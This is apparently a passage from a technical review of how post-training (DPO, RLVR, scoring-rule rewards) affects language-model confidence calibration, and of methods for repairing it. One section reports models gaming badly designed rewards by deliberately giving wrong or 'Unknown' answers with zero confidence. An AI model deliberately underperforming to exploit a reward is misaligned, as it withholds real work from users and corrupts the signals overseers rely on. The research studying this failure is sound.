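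This limit is loose because, with β = 0.1, a ceiling of 3.8 still lets the odds of the preferred answer grow by a factor of e^38. By that point, the push of ordinary DPO has already fallen from 0.5 to about 0.02. The ceiling removes only these last weak pushes, so it should matter mainly when developers train on the same data many times.

The results fit this expectation. After one pass, models trained with the bounded version made between 2.4% and 10.8% fewer confident errors than those trained with ordinary DPO, depending on the starting model. The 10.8% reduction was only 11 errors, from 102 to 91. The next table shows results for Mistral-7B-Instruct over more passes.

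| Passes | Confident errors: ordinary | Bounded | Accuracy: ordinary | Bounded | ECE: ordinary | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% | 0.391 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 0.410 | 0.363 |

After eight passes, the bounded version made 35% fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO. The two runs differed only in the ceiling, so this supports the claim that the steady pressure of DPO produces such errors. But the bounded version's ECE also rose, from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten, while its accuracy did not change. Adding accuracy and ECE as before puts its average confidence at about 76% after one pass and 84% after ten, the same as for ordinary DPO.

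The ceiling therefore didn't stop the growth in average confidence. It preserved accuracy and kept more wrong answers below the 0.95 threshold, though they may still have had a probability of 0.9. A user who accepts everything above 0.95 would benefit, but one with a lower threshold might not.

Stopping early is a simpler remedy, since one pass of ordinary DPO added almost no confident errors. The ceiling also made no real difference to Qwen3-8B, where ordinary DPO had not widened the gap between the top two tokens.

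### Rewards that include a scoring rule

The methods so far reduce a pressure towards overconfidence, but nothing in them is best when the confidence is accurate. Damani and colleagues used a reward that is. Their model writes an answer and a confidence q, and a program sets y to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

y − (q − y)²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is p minus the expected Brier score, which simplifies to

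p² − (q − p)²

Suppose the probability p that the model's answer is correct is 0.6. The average reward is 0.36 if the model states a confidence of 0.6, and 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 if it states 1. A plain reward for correctness averages 0.6 in both cases, so it gives the model no incentive to state 0.6 rather than 1.

The formula also gives the model an incentive to be right. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is p², which grows with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0.

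Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and they removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions so that the model would often have to be unsure. They compared the new reward with RLVR, which rewarded only correctness, and tested the models on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

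| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The scoring rule nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. It also made the confidence scores more informative, which a correction that only lowers every score would not do. In a separate run on mathematics problems, the ECE was 0.10 with the scoring rule and 0.26 without it, while accuracy was about 73% in both cases.

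The correctness reward lowered the ECE on HotpotQA and raised it on the other tests. Accuracy plus ECE, which approximates average confidence when a model is overconfident, rose from about 93% to nearly 100% on both HotpotQA and the other tests. This suggests that the ECE fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose even more than confidence did. An AUROC of 0.50 means that the stated confidence, which had carried little information before, no longer helped distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

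Part of the harm on the other tests may come from how the models were asked for their confidence. The base model's prompt asked for a confidence, while the researchers added a sentence to the end of the RLVR model's answer and let it fill in the number. When the RLVR model had to discuss its uncertainty first, its ECE on the other tests was 0.39, about the same as the base model's. In two further experiments, starting from OLMo-2 and Qwen3-8B, RLVR barely changed the ECE on the other tests. RLVR seems to consistently leave stated confidence badly calibrated, but to make it worse only sometimes.

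The model trained on the scoring rule still had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA without the discussion of uncertainty, so that discussion was not the main reason for the new reward's success. The starting model mattered more. With Qwen3-8B, the new reward reduced the ECE only to 0.23, compared with 0.36 for RLVR.

### When a wrong answer earns more

The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score, so it might seem a better choice for high-precision work. As a reward, however, it can make a model answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose the reward is 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With an honest confidence, the average reward is

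p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

An answer with an even chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model gives it with a confidence of 0. The model therefore earns more by giving such an answer whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

A larger bonus for correctness reduces this problem but cannot remove it. If the bonus is λ and p is very small, the expected bonus is λp and the expected penalty is about p(1 + ln(1/p)). Because ln(1/p) grows without limit as p shrinks, the expected penalty exceeds the expected bonus for any λ once p is small enough. With a bonus of 5.3, for example, the model gains by being wrong only when p is below about 1.3%.

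The Brier score can cause the same behaviour if it has too much weight. If the penalty is doubled, the average reward for reporting confidence honestly is 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 0.5.

Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one, but it could also give the invalid answer −1. The logarithmic reward led it to answer −1 with a confidence of 0 nearly every time, which resulted in a perfect ECE and an accuracy of zero. With the Brier reward, it predicted 34% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic reward did not have this effect, and the model answered 59.5% of the questions correctly.

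In 2026, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* reported the same behaviour on ordinary questions. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards and sorted the test questions by difficulty. The first three columns show accuracy on HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, and the last shows accuracy on the easiest problems in DeepMath, a mathematics collection.

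| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier–log hybrid | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 33.1% |

With the double Brier penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on the hard ones. The formula predicts the larger drop on hard questions because they are more likely to fall below the 50% limit. Some of the trained models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, both faulty rewards made the model stop solving problems altogether.

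A model does not always learn to exploit the loophole. On BigMath, another mathematics collection, the model solved 32% of the hard problems. The double penalty should have made it give up on most of them, but its accuracy hardly changed. A developer therefore can't conclude from one successful run that a reward is safe.

The hybrid in the last row gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. When the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which always rises with p, so the model never gains by deliberately answering wrong. The penalty for a confident error still has no limit. It is 3.6 at 99% confidence and 5.9 at 99.9%, while the Brier reward's penalty is just under 1 at both. The hybrid suits high-precision work in theory, but in these runs it lowered the model's accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems by 20 points.

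### Correctness rewards and token confidence

These rewards act on the confidence a model states in its output. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon and the University of Southern California, instead studies token confidence, measured as the probability of the token that gives the final choice. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on 500 examples from CommonsenseQA, once with SFT and once with RLVR.

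| Training | Qwen3-1.7B: accuracy | ECE | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | ECE | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 0.299 | 77.0% | 0.210 | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| SFT | 68.6% | 0.074 | 79.1% | 0.088 | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| RLVR | 73.7% | 0.244 | 81.8% | 0.170 | 83.8% | 0.148 |

RLVR improved accuracy more than SFT did, but the models remained almost certain of their answers. Their average confidence, calculated as accuracy plus ECE, was 97% to 98% before RLVR and 98% to 99% after it. ECE fell because accuracy rose. SFT reduced the smallest model's average confidence to about 76%, and it produced better calibration than RLVR, including on a test that was not part of the training.

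To find out why RLVR did not help, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each training question from the models before training. On CommonsenseQA, the models gave the final token a probability above 0.99 in between 97.6% and 99.9% of the answers, whether or not the choice was right. Reinforcement learning makes some of a model's own responses more likely, and there were hardly any moderately confident responses to reinforce.

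They attribute this near-certainty to the written reasoning. Once the model has written that the answer is B, its final "B" only copies that conclusion, and the probability of that token no longer reflects any doubt about the reasoning. Agreement confidence may still reveal such doubt, since the model can reach C on another attempt.

The SFT models gave their choice at once while the RLVR models reasoned first, so some of the difference in calibration may come from the reasoning and not from the objective. The starting models appear to be the released versions of Qwen3, which had already been through post-training, so the experiment shows that RLVR failed to repair existing overconfidence, not that RLVR created it. Yaldiz and colleagues report that their variant, which adjusts the probability of the final token during reinforcement learning, kept the accuracy of RLVR and lowered the ECE by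 up to 9 points.

### Rewarding correctness minus confidence

A small change to the correctness reward encourages accurate token confidence. Suppose a model samples answer y with probability p(y), and c(y) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. The reward is c(y) − p(y) instead of c(y). A right answer with probability 0.9 therefore receives 0.1, and a wrong answer with the same probability receives −0.9.

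The usual training step multiplies the reward by the gradient of ln p(y). Averaged over the answers the model might sample, the step is

Σ p(y) × (c(y) − p(y)) × [gradient of ln p(y)]

The gradient of ln p(y) is the gradient of p(y) divided by p(y), so the first factor cancels:

Σ (c(y) − p(y)) × [gradient of p(y)]

The original Brier score, which has one term for every possible answer, is Σ (c(y) − p(y))². Its gradient is −2 Σ (c(y) − p(y)) × [gradient of p(y)]. The average training step is therefore −1/2 times this gradient, so it moves the model towards a better Brier score.

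Subtracting the model's confidence from the correctness reward turns the linear score into the Brier score. If answer y is right on a share q(y) of the questions that the model can't tell apart, the average push on its probability p(y) is then proportional to q(y) − p(y), which is zero when the probabilities are accurate. With the plain correctness reward, the factor is q(y), and nothing stops the model from giving 100% probability to the answer that is most often right.

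The identity holds only if the training software treats the reward as a fixed number. If it also differentiates the p(y) inside the reward, it maximizes p(y) × (c(y) − p(y)). The best probability for an answer considered on its own is then q(y)/2, half the model's true accuracy.

The Brier gradient also becomes very weak near certainty. With two options, a small change in the difference between their raw scores changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.24 at p = 0.6 but 0.001 at p = 0.999, so training is slow to correct a model that is 99.9% sure and often wrong. With the logarithmic loss that SFT uses, the factor cancels and the push is c − p, which may be one reason why SFT lowered confidence so effectively in the Qwen3 models.

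When developers know the right answers and the list of options is short, they can train a model without sampling its answers. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) describe a small model that sends court documents to the right office and returns a probability for every option. They train it directly on proper scoring rules, and point out that this has the same optimum as a calibration reward but avoids the noise of sampling. Reinforcement learning is still useful when a model has to write out its reasoning or produce a number from an unlimited range.

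### Confidence on unfamiliar subjects

A scoring rule rewards accurate confidence on the training questions, but the model may use any available clue to achieve it. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examined which clues ten open models learned to use. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without written reasoning. Before each answer, a linear probe, a simple formula that reads a number from the network's internal state, predicted the probability the model would give to the right option. The researchers trained the probe together with a LoRA add-on, using a loss based on squared error.

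Training and test questions covered different topics. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test questions. After training, the correlation for the probe was 0.73.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with output consistency, which is 1 when a model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads it evenly. Consistency and accuracy are similar when a model puts most of its probability on the correct option, but not when it puts most of it on a wrong one. For example, if a model gives 95% to a wrong option and divides the rest equally among three others, its accuracy on that question is below 2%, but its consistency is about 0.82.

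On medical questions, the predictions of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model gave high confidence to many questions that it reliably got wrong. Its predictions also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although its accuracy was often close to zero. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

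The reason seems to be how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic topics were all similar, whereas the medical and scientific test topics, such as ophthalmology and philosophy, were new. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence also began to follow consistency. Models trained on science or medicine followed consistency on every test, including arithmetic. Over all 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more the predictions resembled consistency instead of accuracy.

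Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn to detect how concentrated their own answers are, which works for any subject, and also learn from the training data which kinds of questions they tend to get wrong, which doesn't transfer. Because text collections contain false statements, a model may be as confident in a false claim as in a true one, with nothing inside the network to distinguish the two.

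The experiment used small models and no reinforcement learning, stated confidence or written reasoning, so it does not directly test the reward of Damani and colleagues. But their results show a similar pattern, with an ECE of 0.03 on the kind of question used in training and 0.21 elsewhere. Their model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers to the same question added up to about 100% on HotpotQA and to more than 100% on unfamiliar tests.

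Such training is most likely to miss errors that a model makes every time. If a model always uses the same wrong conversion factor in a dose calculation, its answers will agree with one another, and its trained confidence may also be high. Training on similar calculations with known answers could teach it to be less confident in such calculations, but training on general questions probably would not.

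## Correcting the confidence of a finished model

Most users receive a model already tuned and cannot retrain it with a better reward. They can still rescale its confidence, fine-tune it a little further or change how they question it. How much these changes help depends on whether tuning has only inflated the model's confidence or has also made that confidence less informative.

### Temperature scaling

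Temperature scaling, the correction that Kadavath and colleagues tried, divides the raw scores z of all the options by one positive number τ, the temperature, before the model converts them into probabilities:

p(i) = e^(z(i)/τ) / Σ e^(z(j)/τ)

Suppose options A to D have scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0. At τ = 1 their probabilities are 83%, 11%, 4% and 2%, and at τ = 2 they are 58%, 21%, 13% and 8%. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number never changes which is highest, so the model still chooses A and its accuracy stays the same.

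To find the right temperature, the user needs questions with known answers and picks the τ that gives the lowest average logarithmic score on them. Writing b for 1/τ, the penalty on one question is ln Σ e^(b·z(j)) − b·z(right), and its slope with respect to b is

Σ p(j) z(j) − z(right)

At the best temperature, this slope averages zero, so the right options score as highly on average as the model's probabilities imply. If they score lower, the model is overconfident and the fitted temperature rises.

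With two options, temperature scaling applies the same increasing function to every confidence, so the answers keep their order. With more options, the order can shift slightly, because the result also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other options. But no temperature can help a model like the imaginary C, which gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

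When real models are highly confident, their confidence scores can barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Huang and colleagues examined the 5,537 answers to which Mistral-7B-Instruct gave an average token probability of at least 0.95. Discarding the least confident fifth raised accuracy only from 74.6% to 77.7%. Lowering all these confidences to about 75% would make them match the answers' average accuracy, but the user would still not know which quarter of the answers to reject.

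The best temperature also depends on the questions. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures for four tuned models, first on multiple-choice exam questions like those in the test and then on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers.

| Model | ECE, no correction | Temperature from similar questions | ECE | Temperature from Alpaca | ECE |
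|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 2.18 | 0.022 | 0.53 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 1.42 | 0.029 | 0.85 | 0.095 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 1.98 | 0.059 | 1.48 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 6.44 | 0.056 | 2.00 | 0.274 |

A temperature below 1 makes a model more confident. Llama and Vicuna were apparently underconfident on Alpaca, so fitting the temperature there sharpened their probabilities and worsened their overconfidence on exam questions. Even with similar questions, the best temperature ranged from 1.4 to 6.4 across models, so one model's best value may be far off for another.

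### Fine-tuning on labelled questions

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao et al.), which attributes overconfidence to preference collapse, corrects the calibration of the same four kinds of model by changing their weights. The paper describes all four as preference-tuned, three with DPO and Vicuna with RLHF. But Vicuna went through only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so its results can test the correction but can't show how preference tuning harms calibration.

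Xiao and colleagues trained each model for five passes over 3,000 questions from MMLU, medical entrance exams and school science. The loss was −ln p(right letter), the ordinary next-token loss on the answer. They call the method calibration-aware fine-tuning, but it is supervised fine-tuning on exam answers, because they left out an additional calibration term that made little difference.

They tested the models on 2,000 new questions from the same sources and on 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a different set of science questions.

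| Model | Same sources: ECE before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: ECE before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

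Fine-tuning gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling on all four models when the questions came from the same sources. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling did as well for Llama and better for Vicuna, while fine-tuning was clearly better for the other two. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy in every case, by one to nine percentage points, which temperature scaling cannot do. Conversation quality changed little on average. GPT-4 chose the fine-tuned Llama's answers over the original's 51.7% of the time, and the fine-tuned Mistral's 47.0% of the time.

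The result depends on how the training is done. When Jin and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, ran the method again on similar questions, the ECE ended near 0.24 on all four models, which was higher than before the repair for three of them. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was twenty times as high, and the models seem to have overfit. Accuracy rose by 5 to 12 points, but Llama's average confidence, estimated by adding ECE to accuracy, was about 96%.

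### Calibratable and non-calibratable models

Xiao and colleagues also offer a theory of when a repair can preserve accuracy. They set a threshold at the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of exactly zero, say 75%. A model below the threshold is in what they call the calibratable regime, where it could become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. A model above it is in the non-calibratable regime and must have some calibration error, because no perfectly calibrated model is that accurate.

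For any accuracy, there is provably some model whose calibration error, averaged over the options, is at most twice the distance between that accuracy and the threshold. At 62% accuracy and a threshold of 75%, this limit is 0.26, but all four models had lower errors than that even before repair. The proof also doesn't guarantee that training will find such a model.

The proof assumes that a model can represent any set of probabilities for any question. Such a model could assign 100% probability to the right answer every time and be both perfectly accurate and perfectly calibrated, so the assumption, taken literally, removes the threshold. A threshold below 100% makes sense only for networks with limited abilities, and Xiao and colleagues leave open how to calculate it for a real network.

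Their evidence for the second regime comes from a version of the method that also trains on the text of the questions. On questions from the same sources as the training questions, it raised Llama's accuracy from 62% to 83%, with an ECE of 0.090. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy rose by only two points. A 21-point gain from 3,000 questions is surprising in tests of knowledge, and some test questions may closely resemble the training questions.

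This version includes an explicit calibration term. In each round, the software sorts the answers into bins by confidence, calculates the accuracy in each bin and pushes the model's confidence towards that accuracy. On three of the four models, the ECE was between 0.09 and 0.10 with the term, about the same as without it, and accuracy was 3 to 8 points lower. On Vicuna, the term reduced the ECE from 0.122 to 0.047, but accuracy fell from 83% to 60%.

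The ECE is a poor training target on its own. When Xiao and colleagues trained on the calibration term alone, the ECE fell to between 0.0002 and 0.013, but accuracy fell to about 25% because the models had learned to guess at random among four options and report a confidence of 25%.

### Using a base model as the reference

Labelled answers are expensive in fields such as medicine, where experts have to supply them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a base model instead of labelled answers in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*. They give the base and tuned models the same unlabelled questions and look for the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

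Questions on which the tuned and base models disagree can distort a temperature fitted to match the base model's probabilities. Suppose a question has two options, and the tuned model gives B more than 50% while the base model gives it 30%. Raising the temperature moves the tuned model's probability for B down towards 50% but never below it, so the closest match is an infinite temperature. The base model's 30% also reflects its knowledge, and the tuned model's preference for B may be well founded. A fit that includes many such questions makes the tuned model underconfident.

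Luo and colleagues therefore use only the questions on which both models choose the same option. The table gives the average ECE over the 57 subjects of MMLU.

| Tuned model | No correction | Base model as reference | Temperature from labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

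The method without labels did about as well as the one with labels, which had only a small set of labelled questions for each subject. With about 250 test questions per subject, chance alone would produce an ECE of several percentage points, so the small differences between the last two columns mean little.

A tuned model can also be corrected using a base model it wasn't built from. On medical exam questions, Luo and colleagues used the base version of Gemma-3-12B to correct GPT-4o, whose base model is not public, and the ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.070. The correction still required GPT-4o's probabilities for the answer options.

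They also corrected the Tulu 3 checkpoints on the same medical questions. Before correction, the ECE was 0.149 for the SFT checkpoint, 0.251 for DPO and 0.252 for RLVR. Correction reduced it to between 0.046 and 0.060 for all three. DPO therefore added about ten points of calibration error on this test, and RLVR added almost none. Because a single temperature removed most of that error, the harm from DPO on multiple-choice questions looks more like inflated confidence than lost information, although the ECE alone cannot confirm this.

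Base models are a less reliable reference for answers that require reasoning. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) measured the probabilities that the base versions of five Qwen3 reasoning models assigned to the tuned models' outputs. On mathematics, science and trivia questions, these probabilities were a poor guide compared with agreement among repeated samples from the tuned model. The result fits Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that written reasoning worsens the calibration of base models.

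*BaseCal* (2026) also uses base-model signals without labels, but it works from the tuned model's hidden states, the values computed inside the network, instead of adjusting its output probabilities. Hidden states may contain more information about whether an answer is right. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones. In the last layers of the Mistral model they started from, the probes reached an AUROC of about 0.81, compared with 0.66 for token confidence in a similar test. These probes needed labelled answers as well as access to the network.

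### Training for wider probabilities

Jin and colleagues wanted a correction that would still work when the questions changed. Their method, CALM, replaces the single temperature with a separate temperature and score shift for every token in the vocabulary. It trains these together with a LoRA add-on.

Training is a bilevel optimization, with two levels. The lower level fits the model to example answers with the ordinary next-token loss. The upper level adjusts the temperatures and shifts to spread the model's probabilities as widely as possible on other questions, without using their answers, while keeping a good fit to the example answers. Solving this exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so CALM instead runs twenty ordinary training steps on a copy of the model and uses the fall in loss to estimate how far the current weights are from the best fit.

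Spreading out probabilities does not necessarily make them accurate. Spreading them as far as possible would give every option 25%, and only the lower level prevents this. The method therefore assumes that the model starts out overconfident.

The ECE on exam questions fell for all four models after training on Alpaca, from 0.178 to 0.105 for Llama, from 0.058 to 0.038 for Vicuna, from 0.112 to 0.088 for OLMo and from 0.335 to 0.082 for Mistral. However, Mistral's accuracy dropped from 59.8% to 51.6%, because separate temperatures and shifts can change which option scores highest. The results for Mistral and Llama also varied widely between runs. Over three runs, the ECE averaged 0.149 for Mistral (standard deviation 0.121) and 0.110 for Llama (standard deviation 0.085).

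In a test with free-form answers, the models trained on factual questions from PopQA and answered factual questions from TriviaQA. The ECE of their agreement confidence averaged 0.067 with CALM, 0.085 without correction, and 0.111 with calibration-aware fine-tuning. With 300 test questions, small differences may be chance, but additional training can evidently make a model's calibration worse.

When the fitting and test questions were similar, plain temperature scaling beat CALM on all four models. Temperature scaling took less than a minute, while CALM took about two hours of training on one A100 graphics processor.

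### Prompts, second thoughts and votes

Huang and colleagues tested five ways to catch confident errors without retraining:

- a prompt telling the model to answer "I do not know" unless it was completely confident
- a second turn asking the model to review its answer
- a vote among repeated samples
- layer contrast, which subtracts scores computed partway through the network from the final ones
- a limit on entropy, above which the model abstains

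The test used 4,422 questions that the models had answered confidently, half of them wrongly and half correctly. Each cell in the table below gives the share of confident errors removed, followed by the share of correct answers kept.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Tulu 3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answering, repeated | 3.7% / 99.8% | 0.5% / 100% | 3.2% / 99.7% | 0.5% / 98.8% |
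| Cautious prompt | 7.8% / 97.2% | 74.8% / 65.2% | 5.0% / 98.7% | 18.3% / 92.0% |
| Self-correction | 6.8% / 99.2% | 6.0% / 99.3% | 13.4% / 93.6% | 99.5% / 1.9% |
| Voting | 6.3% / 99.0% | 1.5% / 100% | 5.2% / 99.5% | 4.6% / 98.6% |
| Layer contrast | 6.2% / 99.5% | 5.7% / 80.5% | 3.4% / 99.0% | 2.2% / 98.3% |
| Entropy limit | 8.3% / 97.7% | 7.7% / 98.3% | 7.4% / 98.7% | 4.8% / 99.0% |

Among results that kept at least 97% of the right answers, no method removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors. Even that figure overstates the benefit for Mistral, because asking again in the ordinary way removed 3.7%. Voting failed because the errors are stable, with about 68% of Mistral's confident errors coming back unchanged in repeated samples. The main text describes a vote among ten samples, but the appendix describes a vote among five. Self-correction made the Tulu model abandon nearly all its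 answers, whether right or wrong.

The 97% rule suits a general assistant better than high-precision work, where sending a right answer to a human checker does far less harm than accepting a wrong one. The cautious prompt removed 449 of Qwen3-8B's 600 confident errors, but also 209 of its 600 right answers. If the same rates held for all the confident answers Qwen gave in the larger test of 22,267 questions, the error rate among those it still answered would fall from 25.6% to about 12%. That is a large improvement from one added instruction, but still too high to accept the answers unchecked. The same instruction did almost nothing for Llama-3.1-8B, so users need to test it on each model.

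### Access, labels and new questions

The methods differ in what they require and in how they cope with unfamiliar questions:

| Method | Requirements | When the questions change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Token probabilities and labelled answers | Better on all four models with ARC-Challenge; worse on two of four when fitted on Alpaca |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Weights and labelled answers (3,000 in the main test) | Better on all four with ARC-Challenge; worse on two of four when trained on Alpaca |
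| Base model as reference | Token probabilities from the tuned model and a base model | Users can fit it again without labels; poor where answers need reasoning |
| CALM | Weights and example answers | Lower average ECE on all four exam tests, but unstable on two, with some loss of accuracy |
| Cautious prompt, self-correction, voting | Only the model's text | Tested on factual questions only; results depend heavily on the model |

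Refitting a temperature takes little effort, so a user with token probabilities and some labelled answers can keep a separate temperature for each kind of task. It is hard to notice when the task has changed, because the corrected probabilities look just as plausible on new questions as on the old ones.

A person who can use a model only through a chat window has fewer options. Besides the methods in the last row, they can copy the answer into their own message before asking how likely it is to be right. For numeric ranges, they can use conformal intervals, which need labelled answers but no token probabilities.

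## Evidence from current commercial models and professional fields

Most of the controlled experiments used open models with at most 72 billion parameters. People who need exact answers often use commercial models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, whose developers don't release model versions from each training stage and rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no such results in the reports for nine model families, though they note that their review was illustrative and may have missed isolated cases. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from public tests in which testers ask a model for its confidence, let it decline to answer, or repeat the same question several times.

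### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard ranks models on 2,500 very difficult questions that Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety collected from nearly 1,000 specialists. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. Each model is prompted to give a final answer and estimate its confidence, and a second model compares the answer with the key.

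The leaderboard shows accuracy alongside a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. To calculate this error, the software sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root. On the same bins, the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE, because squaring gives large gaps extra weight. A model's average confidence cannot exceed its accuracy plus the RMS error.

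The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists models from the leaderboard as of February 2026. The last column below adds the two published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Upper limit on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 50 points | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 points | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 points | 91% |
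| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 points | 89% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 points | 84% |

When the test first appeared, every model had a calibration error above 80 points and an accuracy below 10%. The stronger models in the table have much smaller errors, but the upper limits on their confidence are about the same as the weak models'. Much of the improvement may have come from more correct answers rather than lower confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the six, but its calibration error was slightly larger than Claude Opus 4.6's.

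Later results on the leaderboard show that a model can be better calibrated. The models in second and third place are almost equally accurate, at 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51 points. Their average confidence can therefore be at most about 67% and 97%, respectively. High accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee good calibration. Among the top ten models, the errors range from 20 to 57 points, and the entry for the recent Claude Sonnet 5.5 lists no calibration error.

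These calibration errors probably overstate how overconfident the models would be on ordinary questions. Scale Labs accepted an exact-answer question only if several leading models of the time got it wrong. Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. A test of only those 200 would show a calibration error of 80 points, although the model's confidence was accurate on the full set. Scale Labs did not use newer models to select the questions, so the selection should inflate their calibration errors less, which may explain some of the apparent progress.

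Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect. According to the encyclopedia article, the research organization FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the test's makers partly replicated the finding. If 10% of a key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly with 99% confidence will score only 90%. The makers have since released a corrected version, which they keep updating.

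### Answering or declining

A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields including law, health, business and software engineering. A right answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining leaves the score unchanged. This is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with a confidence threshold of 50%, which is far below what high-precision work requires.

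The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The two published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon are a net score of 54 and a "hallucination rate" of 11%, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right. If a is the share of right answers and w the share of wrong ones, then a − w = 0.54 and w = 0.11(1 − a), which gives a ≈ 0.59 and w ≈ 0.05.

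The next table applies this arithmetic to results that Artificial Analysis published at different times in 2026. The error rate in the last column is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of right and wrong answers. All figures are approximate because the published ones are whole numbers.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Error rate among answers |
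|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | First | 56% | 40% | 4% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | First | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
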